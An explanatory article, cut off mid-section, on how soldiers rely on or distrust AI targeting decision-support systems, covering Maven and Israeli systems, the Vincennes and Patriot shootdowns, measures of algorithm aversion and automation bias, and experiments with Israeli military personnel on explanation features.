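# Soldiers' distrust of targeting algorithms and the effect of adding explanations

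## AI advice in targeting and the two ways to misuse it

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a human then accepts or rejects. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence. More recently they have added machine learning, so a DSS can now search satellite pictures and sensor data and propose targets to an officer. The officer still makes the final decision, and researchers have begun to test how well soldiers and cadets use the advice. In some experiments, military personnel trusted a recommended strike less when it came from an algorithm than when a human analyst recommended the same strike, especially when many civilians might die. Showing them more of the basis for the recommendation narrowed the difference.

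### From sensor to decision

Targeting is a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that staff can use a DSS at any of these steps.

Suppose a truck may be carrying a missile launcher. A satellite or drone photographs it, and radar, infrared sensors or intercepted signals may provide more data. The Maven Smart System, the American DSS that Palantir builds, combines this data in one place and draws on more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images detect the truck and classify it. The screen then outlines it in yellow, and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool proposes which aircraft or other platform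 should attack and with which munition. Staff check the proposal against other intelligence and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the civilian deaths, injuries and destruction expected from a strike on a military target. The proposal then goes to the officer with the authority to approve or reject it.

An officer receiving AI targeting advice mostly sees a conclusion, shown as an outlined object on a map or image, a label and a suggested weapon. The outline looks the same whether the label is based on one blurred photograph or on several sources that agree. An *explanation feature* is any part of the interface that shows what a recommendation is based on, such as source data, a confidence score or stated reasons.

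The officer also sees only what the earlier steps have passed on. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) studied reported Israeli practice and argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain human involvement, despite the harmless-sounding label "support". An officer can reject a bad nomination but isn't called on to judge the objects the software passed over.

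### The systems in use

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official there credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or roughly 340 a day. The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Not all these users work on targets, since the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

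AI targeting tools appeal to militaries because they save time and manpower. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

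Israel's two best-known systems are Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which searches data on large numbers of people for suspected combatants. Far less is public about how widely Israeli forces use them in 2026. In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished in March, the political scientist Jon Lindsay describes both as decision-support systems that Israel has used "in the Gaza war and elsewhere". Accounts of how officers handle the output rest largely on press reports. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution more generally that people without privileged access can seldom establish what part a decision-support system played in a particular strike.

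### Aversion, bias and appropriate reliance

*Reliance* is whether a person follows advice, while trust is how the person reports feeling about its source. The two can differ, as when an officer says that a system is untrustworthy but approves its targets anyway.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One recommendation and one decision give four possible outcomes:

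| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to rely on an algorithm's advice less than its accuracy warrants, or less than on equally good advice from a human. *Automation bias* is a tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias: failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and acting on a false alarm. A single case of relying on a system too little or too much is little evidence that a person has either tendency. A person without one tendency does not necessarily have the other, and a well-trained officer may show neither.

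Governments have worried more about automation bias than about aversion. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, explicitly asks states to train personnel to guard against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues object that aversion can do as much harm, using a warship as their example.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with about 290 people on board. In the usual account, which Kahn and colleagues repeat, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this account.

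The sensor data were correct. The ship's recordings show that the Airbus climbed steadily from take-off and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. In the ship's combat information centre, a petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the true altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigating admiral concluded that a captain relying only on the system's data might not have fired. This case fits the usual story, in which officers took a colleague's word over a correct instrument.

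But Aegis never identified the plane as an airliner. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, which it left to the crew. The only transponder code that Aegis recorded from the plane was in a mode open to both civil and military aircraft, so it could not show which kind the plane was. The crew labeled the plane "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for a track coming out of Iran.

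The more specific label, an Iranian F-14 fighter, came from a military transponder code that an operator saw on his indicator and attributed to the approaching plane. According to the inquiry, he had left the device's range setting on the airfield at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off from there, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew thus disregarded good altitude data, which looks like aversion, but they also put too much faith in one stray reading on identity, which does not.

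The displays made matters worse because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The Chairman recommended looking for a way to mark a contact there as ascending or descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, also explores whether a mix-up of track numbers produced the reports of descent. The ship's computer had first numbered the airliner 4474 and then switched to 4131. Minutes later, an allied ship reported a strike aircraft far to the south-east as 4474, so anyone who then called up that number would have read the wrong plane's altitude. The inquiry ruled out a crossover of tracks in the data link, but it never found a satisfactory explanation for the reports of descent.

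The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The Chairman doubted it, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield, closing on his ship and ignoring his warnings.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three airmen. On 22 March it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and on 2 April it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports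 that US Patriot units made eleven engagements in that campaign. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) were against these friendly aircraft.

Writers on automation bias cite the case as over-reliance, and the official reviews support this reading. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

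Blaming the Tornado shootdown on gullible operators oversimplifies it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew and did not reply when the battery queried it. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers had only a narrow view of the airspace around them. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, although the threat from Iraq called for much tighter ones. Everything the battery's crew could see agreed with the classification, and they followed their rules of engagement in firing. The Defense Science Board lists three shortfalls, with poor identification signals and the lack of a shared air picture ahead of the automation.

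Hawley traces the problem further back, to operational test findings that did not reach operator training or tactics. The tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. He uses the term automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. This matters for the definition because a crew can hardly match its reliance to the system's accuracy if nobody has told it what that accuracy is.

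Both incidents come from air defence, where a crew may believe it is under attack and has minutes at most to decide. An officer reviewing a building on a target list often has longer and is rarely in personal danger from it. The cases show that either error can kill, but they are weaker evidence of how often each occurs in the work that Maven or Gospel supports.

### When distrust is correct

Rejecting a system's advice is a mistake only if the advice was right. A system may be bad at the task it was designed for, or good at that task but poor at the one it is used for, as Patriot was. The Defense Science Board observed that Patriot's automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties.

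Those figures also show how a low error rate can mislead. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but real missiles were so rare that the same two errors made up almost a fifth of all engagements. The second figure is the useful one for a soldier deciding whether to fire, because it measures how often a decision to fire was wrong.

If many of the ground targets a DSS proposes are wrong, an officer who rejects the doubtful ones is relying on it appropriately, even if the officer approves a much smaller share of its nominations than of a human analyst's. The lower approval rate would show aversion to the DSS only if the analyst's nominations were no more accurate. A Patriot crew that had refused to believe its screen on 22 March 2003 would have been right, but would still have counted as distrustful on any measure that records only how often people follow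 advice.

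## How experiments measure distrust of an algorithm

Experimenters can better separate distrust from good judgement because they control conditions that nobody controls in war. They can change only the supposed source of a recommendation, ask people for their own answer before showing them any advice, or use cases with a known right answer.

### The approval gap

In the simplest design, researchers show two randomly assigned groups identical strike recommendations, including the target, the evidence and the expected civilian deaths. They tell one group that a human analyst produced the recommendations and the other that a decision support system (DSS) did. The *approval gap* is the approval rate in the human-analyst group minus the rate in the DSS group, so rates of 60% and 50% give a gap of 10 percentage points. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026)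 describes an experiment of this type with Israeli military personnel.

The human-analyst group is needed because people discount advice from almost anyone. Officers who overrule a DSS half the time may distrust software, or they may prefer their own opinion to any adviser's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) make this point in *Algorithm appreciation* about earlier research, much of which had compared people's reliance on an algorithm with their reliance on their own judgment. They also argue that the algorithm and the human must give equally good advice, and giving both groups identical recommendations ensures this.

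The label can still carry information. An officer who has heard that targeting software often mistakes farm vehicles for launchers has reason to give lower ratings to anything labelled "DSS", even if the recommendations in the experiment are as good as the analyst's. The gap therefore combines prejudice against software with reasonable guesses about its accuracy. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by telling both groups how accurate their source has been.

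### Caution and aversion

If officers approve fewer DSS-recommended strikes when more civilians are at risk, they may distrust the software more, or they may want to be surer of any target when a strike could kill more people.

A short calculation shows how much surer they should be. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *C* the cost of a wrong one, and count a rejected strike as zero. On average, approving is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive, and approval is the better choice, when

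*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the harm of a wrong strike (*C*) equals the benefit of a correct one (*B*), the officer should approve any strike with more than a 50% chance of being correct. The threshold rises to 80% if the harm is four times the benefit, and to 90% if it is nine times. Expected civilian harm raises the threshold in two ways. Striking the wrong building does more harm when it is full of people, which increases *C*. Bystanders also die when the target is correct, which reduces *B*, and if *B* falls to zero, no degree of certainty justifies the strike.

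Nothing in the formula refers to who gave the advice. The source matters only through *p*, so two equally accurate sources should have the same approval rate, and higher stakes should lower both rates equally. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Low expected civilian harm | High expected civilian harm | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval, human analyst** | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| **Approval, DSS** | 66% | 38% | 28 points |
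| **Approval gap** | 4 points | 12 points | |

When the stakes rose, approval fell by 28 points for the DSS's strikes and by 20 points for the analyst's. The 20-point drop is caution, since it occurred even without the algorithm. The gap between the two was already 4 points at lower stakes and grew to 12, so the higher stakes added 8 points of aversion to the algorithm. A researcher who had tested only the DSS might have attributed the whole 28-point drop to distrust of machines.

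Even the 8 points could arise without officers coming to think worse of the software as the stakes rose. An officer might believe throughout that the analyst is right 90% of the time and the DSS 80%. At a threshold of 75%, this officer would approve strikes recommended by either source, but raising the threshold to 85% would open a gap, because the officer would then approve only the analyst's.

Growth in a gap is also hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences, and each of the four approval rates adds random error. With 1,000 officers split evenly across the four rates and making one decision each, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the 12-point gap and about 12 points for the 8-point growth, so only the gap would be distinguishable from chance. Researchers therefore need large samples, or several decisions from each officer, to show that higher stakes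 increase aversion.

The gap also does not show which source the officers trusted correctly. In the example, officers approve 50 of every 100 high-harm recommendations under the analyst's name and 38 under the DSS's, a gap of 12 points. If only 40 of the strikes deserved approval, the analyst's group approved at least 10 that it should have refused, while the DSS group may have made as few as two mistakes. The error would then be too much trust in the analyst. If 60 deserved approval, both groups approved too few, and the DSS group fell further short.

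### Revising an answer after advice

An approval rate also does not indicate what people would have decided alone. To find out, psychologists ask participants for a first answer, show them the advice and let them revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used a sequence like this.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is *weight on advice*:

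weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 and then revised the guess to 153 moved 10 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives a weight on advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues reset those scores to 0 and 1 respectively. The score is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the calculation would divide by zero.

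The experiment also varied the stated source of the advice. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. They showed the opposite of algorithm aversion, though on a task where nobody could get hurt.

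The figure of 0.45 needs a comparison group to interpret. A common benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two equally accurate guesses usually beats picking one, but people generally give advice less weight than that, so 0.45 doesn't necessarily show distrust of the algorithm. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis with an average weight of 0.39. It reports 0.58 among contestants on a Norwegian game show who could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. The high stakes may have made the contestants more open to advice, but so may the strange questions, such as how far a cow walks in a day, and being able to choose when to ask for help.

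The average weight given to advice can also describe very few of the participants, because scores tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. Many people keep their own estimate, adopt the advice, or average the two. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed the data from Logg and colleagues and found that the preference for algorithms came from people adopting the advice outright more often, not from giving it more weight when they averaged.

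An officer either approves a strike or doesn't, so studies of targeting mostly use a yes-or-no measure called *switching*. It scores 1 if the final answer differs from the first and 0 if it doesn't. Switching is informative only when the advice contradicts the first answer. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), students played rock-paper-scissors against each other, and an algorithm advised half of them after their first choice. The advised players rejected 50.2% of the advice that contradicted their first choice but only 6.1% of the advice that agreed with it. The rejection rate across all advice was 35.2%, but that figure depends heavily on how often the algorithm happened to agree with the player.

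A person who refuses to switch doesn't necessarily distrust the adviser. Kahn and colleagues scored West Point cadets partly on whether they rejected correct advice, but acknowledge that some may just have been confident in their first answer. Asking for a first answer also makes the task less like targeting than the approval-gap design does, because an officer using Maven usually sees the system's label from the start and may never form an independent view. Committing to an answer first could make people more resistant to the advice than they would be at work.

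### Scoring reliance against the truth

To tell good reliance from bad, researchers need to know the right answer as well. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compare the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer with the truth, and calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person adopted the advice.
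- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

Experiments need both rates to measure whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews, half of which it had misjudged, to have enough bad advice to study. Without explanations, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 29.6% of the time. They kept a correct first answer 71.9% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. A second group saw the same advice with the words that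 had most influenced the AI highlighted, and their rates were 38.9% and 69.5%. The rise in the first rate was borderline statistically significant, and the fall in the second could easily have been due to chance. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without making people more likely to follow wrong advice.

A single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice, because if most of the advice is right, they can raise the score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no sign that explanations had helped them tell right advice from wrong.

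Researchers who don't collect participants' answers before showing the AI's advice can still check that advice against the correct answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the US Army, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. The researchers recorded separately how often participants followed the AI when it was right, when it was wrong with high confidence, and when it was wrong with suitably low confidence. Showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow high-confidence errors and less likely to follow low-confidence ones. A single rate for all wrong advice would have obscured this difference. Without a first answer, however, researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the AI or reached the same answer independently.

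Schemmer and colleagues and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because agreement is not evidence of reliance. This is sensible for measuring reliance, but it leaves out some of the worst mistakes in targeting. If the Patriot crew had on their own mistaken the British Tornado for a missile, as the software did, the shootdown would not count in either rate.

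Scoring each case as right or wrong also treats bad luck as bad judgement. If a source is right 95% of the time and the threshold for following it is 80%, an officer should follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose instead comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. An officer who approved the right number of DSS targets, but the wrong ones, would show the second kind of loss. Because both losses are measured in payoffs, a serious mistake counts for more than a trivial one.

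All these methods require a known correct answer. Experimenters have one for hotel reviews and pictures of aircraft, but not for whether killing a commander is worth the lives of ten bystanders. They can specify whether the commander is in the building and score that part of the decision. For the rest, they can compare approval rates, which is one reason to keep using the approval gap despite its limits.

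### What questionnaires add

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than running any of these experiments, but their answers are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw highlighting adopted more of the correct advice than those who didn't. But average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without it, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

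A trust score also doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

Questionnaires are more useful alongside a behavioural measure because they can help explain the behaviour. When an officer sticks with a first answer, separate ratings of confidence in that answer and trust in the DSS can help distinguish self-assurance from distrust. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future studies measure trust before and after people receive the advice.

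## Two experiments with Israeli military personnel

Shereshevsky ran his study with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa. Their article, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July and covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a DSS, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Adding explanation features reduced the difference.

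The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the article's abstract in a blog post, *AI for Military Support* (2026). The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay report the direction of the results and are good evidence that these soldiers trusted the software less, but neither gives approval rates, effect sizes or a breakdown of participants by rank and service.

### The replica and the human analyst

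The project summary *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a planned survey with simulated decisions, in which military personnel would assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. The researchers thought personnel might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the limitations of AI and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

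Officers who expect to be blamed for a machine's mistake may reject its target even if they believe the target is probably genuine. Approval rates don't distinguish these officers from those who think the software is inaccurate, so they are an imperfect measure of distrust.

For the DSS, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functionality of a system used in military targeting, producing what they call a "high-fidelity replica". In the abstract, they do not name the system or explain how they reconstructed it. A replica has an advantage over a written description of "an algorithm", which leaves each participant to imagine a different product. But it can't reproduce experience with the real system. Someone who has worked with a DSS for months may have seen how often its nominations are wrong, whereas a survey participant has only the screen and whatever they have heard about such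 software.

According to the project summary, reports about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza had already started debates about trust, accuracy and international law. These participants had probably heard a good deal about such targeting, so some of the gap may reflect the reputation of particular Israeli systems such as Lavender. Soldiers elsewhere might respond differently to the same screen.

The replica could also have affected the comparison between the groups. If the DSS group saw a map with outlined targets and the human-analyst group read a short written report, the groups differed in format as well as source. A participant who found the map confusing would then have looked averse to algorithms. The two published summaries don't make clear whether both groups saw the same screen.

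In the Israel Defense Forces, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. Few of the 2,015 participants are likely to have held that authority, so the results probably apply more to soldiers in general than to the people who approve strikes. Experienced officers could be either more or less trusting, depending on what they have learned from using the software.

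### The wider gap at high collateral damage

Caution alone should have lowered approval equally for both sources, so the larger gap between them in high-damage cases suggests that the source mattered more when more civilians were likely to die.

Without the four approval rates, it is hard to judge how much stronger the preference for the analyst was at high damage, because approval rates can't differ much when nearly everyone approves. For example, if participants had approved 97% of the analyst's low-damage strikes and 95% of the DSS's, but 60% and 50% of the high-damage ones, the gap would have grown from 2 to 10 percentage points. But the odds of approval (approvals divided by rejections) would have been 1.7 times as high for the analyst as for the DSS at low damage and 1.5 times as high at high damage, so by that measure the preference for the analyst would have weakened slightly.

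Both measures are valid. The gap in percentage points shows how many strikes depend on the source of the advice, which is what matters to people living near the target. The odds are more useful for judging whether high stakes changed how soldiers regarded the software. A finding that aversion was strongest at high collateral damage could be true when measured in percentage points but doubtful when measured in odds.

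### What "no evidence of automation bias" means

Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. This matters because, as he points out, legal and ethical scholars often assume, usually without data, that officers will defer to AI until human judgement becomes a formality. If soldiers generally trusted software more than human colleagues, the study should have found a gap in the opposite direction.

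People can trust a machine less than an analyst and still trust it too much. Suppose soldiers approve 90 out of 100 wrong recommendations when they come from an analyst, and 80 when they come from a decision support system (DSS). The gap shows aversion to the algorithm, but the soldiers still approve most of the mistaken DSS strikes. Researchers can detect this kind of automation bias only by using recommendations known to be wrong, and neither the abstract nor the essay mentions any. The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but much weaker evidence about whether they approve too many strikes or too few.

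### Was the gap reduced or eliminated?

In their abstract, the researchers report that explanation features reduce aversion, while Shereshevsky writes in his essay that more detailed information "eliminated the gap between the groups". Both descriptions could come from the same data, because researchers often treat a gap as absent when it is too small to distinguish from chance.

If half of the participants took part in each experiment and each person made one decision, the margin of error for the overall gap in each experiment would be roughly 6 points. An observed gap of 5 points in the second experiment would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero, but also compatible with a real gap of 11. If the first experiment had found a gap of 12 points, the 7-point drop between experiments would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the drop might also be due to chance. The margins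 would be smaller if each participant judged several strikes.

To show that the gap had disappeared, the researchers would need a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any meaningful difference. It is safer to say that the gap was "reduced", since both accounts support that.

Comparing the two experiments is also less reliable because the participants were different people and may have answered at different points in a war, between which views of the enemy and of military software could have changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people within a single experiment to see the extra information or not.

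### Which approvals changed

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that soldiers approved more of the software's strikes. The following figures are invented, and each of the last three rows would count as a complete success if the gap were the only measure:

| | Approval, human analyst | Approval, DSS | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No added information** | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| **DSS approvals rise** | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
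| **Analyst approvals fall** | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| **Both rise** | 72% | 72% | 0 points |

In the second row, approvals rise by 120 for every 1,000 strikes that a DSS proposes, and in the fourth they rise by 240. In the third row, approvals of DSS strikes stay the same, while approvals of an analyst's strikes fall by 120 for every 1,000 proposed. The researchers' phrase "reduces algorithmic aversion" suggests that approval of DSS strikes rose, but the gap would also have narrowed if approval of the analyst's strikes had fallen.

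The interpretation also depends on who received the extra information. Shereshevsky writes of giving it to "participants" and then of the gap between "the groups", which suggests but does not establish that both groups received it. If both did, the source made less difference once soldiers could see more of the evidence. If only the DSS group did, the comparison was unequal. Soldiers might still have trusted the software less than an analyst, and approved its strikes only because they had more evidence for them than the other group had for the analyst's.

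### Explaining the algorithm or adding evidence

The researchers call the added features "explainable AI". Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes this field as a response to opaque AI, where it is unclear how or why a system reached its decision. A reader of *Black Box Warfare*, commenting on Schneier's post, said the second experiment's scenarios contained three points of source data. If that is right, participants may have learned more from the features about the target than about the algorithm.

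A drone photograph and an intercepted radio message help an officer judge whether the truck is carrying a missile launcher, but they don't show why the software labelled the truck a launcher. The software may have relied mostly on the truck's length or on its being parked near a known depot, and an officer who found the photograph convincing would never learn this.

Extra evidence can close an approval gap even if nobody's opinion of the software changes. The officer in the earlier example believes that the analyst is right 90% of the time and the DSS 80%, and at a threshold of 85% approves only the analyst's recommendation. By Bayes' rule, an intercepted message that is three times as likely if the target is genuine as if it isn't would triple the odds that the target is genuine. The odds would rise from 9:1 to 27:1 (about 96%) for the analyst's target and from 4:1 to 12:1 (about 92%) for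 the DSS's, so the officer would approve both.

If the message had counted equally strongly against the target, the probabilities would have fallen to 75% and 57%, and the officer would have rejected both. The gap would have closed either way, but the officer would still think the DSS was the less accurate source and would know no more about how it worked.

This calculation assumes the message is new evidence. If the DSS had already used the message to choose the target, its 80% accuracy would partly reflect such evidence, and an officer who tripled the odds would be counting the message twice. Seeing the message would still be useful, because the system is probably right more than 80% of the time when its evidence is strong and less often when it is weak, and the source data help an officer tell these cases apart.

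An experiment could separate the two effects by giving source data to half of the DSS group and half of the human-analyst group. If approval changed by the same amount for both sources, participants would be treating the data as evidence about targets. A larger change for the DSS would suggest that the data also reduced a doubt specific to software. Even then, participants might have doubted only that the system had any evidence, and source data can resolve that doubt without showing how the algorithm used the data.

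Officers have to decide about the target, so evidence about it may be more useful to an armed force than an account of how the algorithm works. If the features supplied such evidence, the result supports letting officers see the intelligence behind a nomination, but it gives little indication of whether they would respond the same way to a confidence score or to a list of the factors that influenced the software.

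### More thoughtful evaluations

According to the abstract, the explanation features also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the algorithm's recommendations, but the abstract does not specify how this was measured. If participants took longer to decide, that could be because they had more to read. If they felt more certain, that could be because they had seen more material, regardless of its quality. A rise in approvals would show even less, because a soldier can approve a strike without much thought.

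Better evidence that participants were thinking about the source data would be that they approved more strikes when it was strong and fewer when it was weak or contradictory. To test this, the researchers would have had to vary the strength of the data between scenarios. If every scenario came with convincing data, participants who read it carefully would have given the same answers as those who were merely reassured by seeing some data.

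### Personal traits

The researchers also found that trust in military AI varied with "individual predispositions", which the abstract does not list. According to the same comment on Schneier's post, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, while technological literacy was linked to participants' certainty about their decisions. A blog comment is a weak source for these details, and it does not include effect sizes.

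The link with politics is at least plausible. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes separate experiments in which people, including Israelis, read about a planned strike on a military headquarters in a populated area. They then stated the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. In most of these experiments, the researchers also asked how many deaths were unavoidable, to separate moral views from beliefs about what the strike required, which an approval rate combines.

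None of these traits necessarily explains distrust of algorithms. A trait helps explain it only if it changes approval of one source's recommendations more than the other's. Vengefulness and politics may simply make people more willing to strike. If vengeful soldiers approve strikes 20 percentage points more often than others, whether a human or an algorithm recommends them, the gap in approval between the two sources is the same for both groups.

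### From the survey to a war

Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and urges caution about its findings. He wants future research to identify the conditions in which people rely on AI more or less. Some of those conditions, such as lethal consequences and pressure from commanders for more targets, are difficult to create in a survey. Participants who know they are being studied may be more careful than they would be at work, but they may also approve an imaginary strike more easily than a real one. Time is a particular concern for explanation features. The magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers spent roughly 20 seconds on each decision about a Lavender target, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, and an officer working at that speed could hardly examine source data.

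The experiments also concern how people judge a target they are given, whereas a DSS changes how many targets they receive. Shereshevsky considers the change in volume the more profound risk, a view he bases on theoretical analysis rather than the experiments. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. At the invented approval rates of 60% for the analyst and 48% for the DSS, officers would approve 60 targets from the human-led process and 8,760 from the AI system. Aversion on that scale would prevent about 2,200 strikes a year, but the DSS would still lead to 146 times as many strikes as the analysts.

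All of those strikes could be lawful, so Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored tighter rules on proportionality, the legal ban on civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. One option is to presume that a DSS-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule would cover the kind of strike on which participants were already most reluctant to follow the software, and it would still apply if better explanations made them less reluctant.

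## What cadets, officers and other samples show

The Israeli approval gap may not be typical of soldiers elsewhere. Researchers have tested cadets and officers in the United States, Australia and Belgium on related tasks, as well as civilians in nine countries. None of these studies copied the Israeli design, and only two compared an AI adviser with a human one. In those two, distrust of the AI was weak or absent.

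### Aircraft identification at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and asked whether each plane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. The cadets had to check the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then did five easy rounds and five hard ones, in which they could not see one of the three features.

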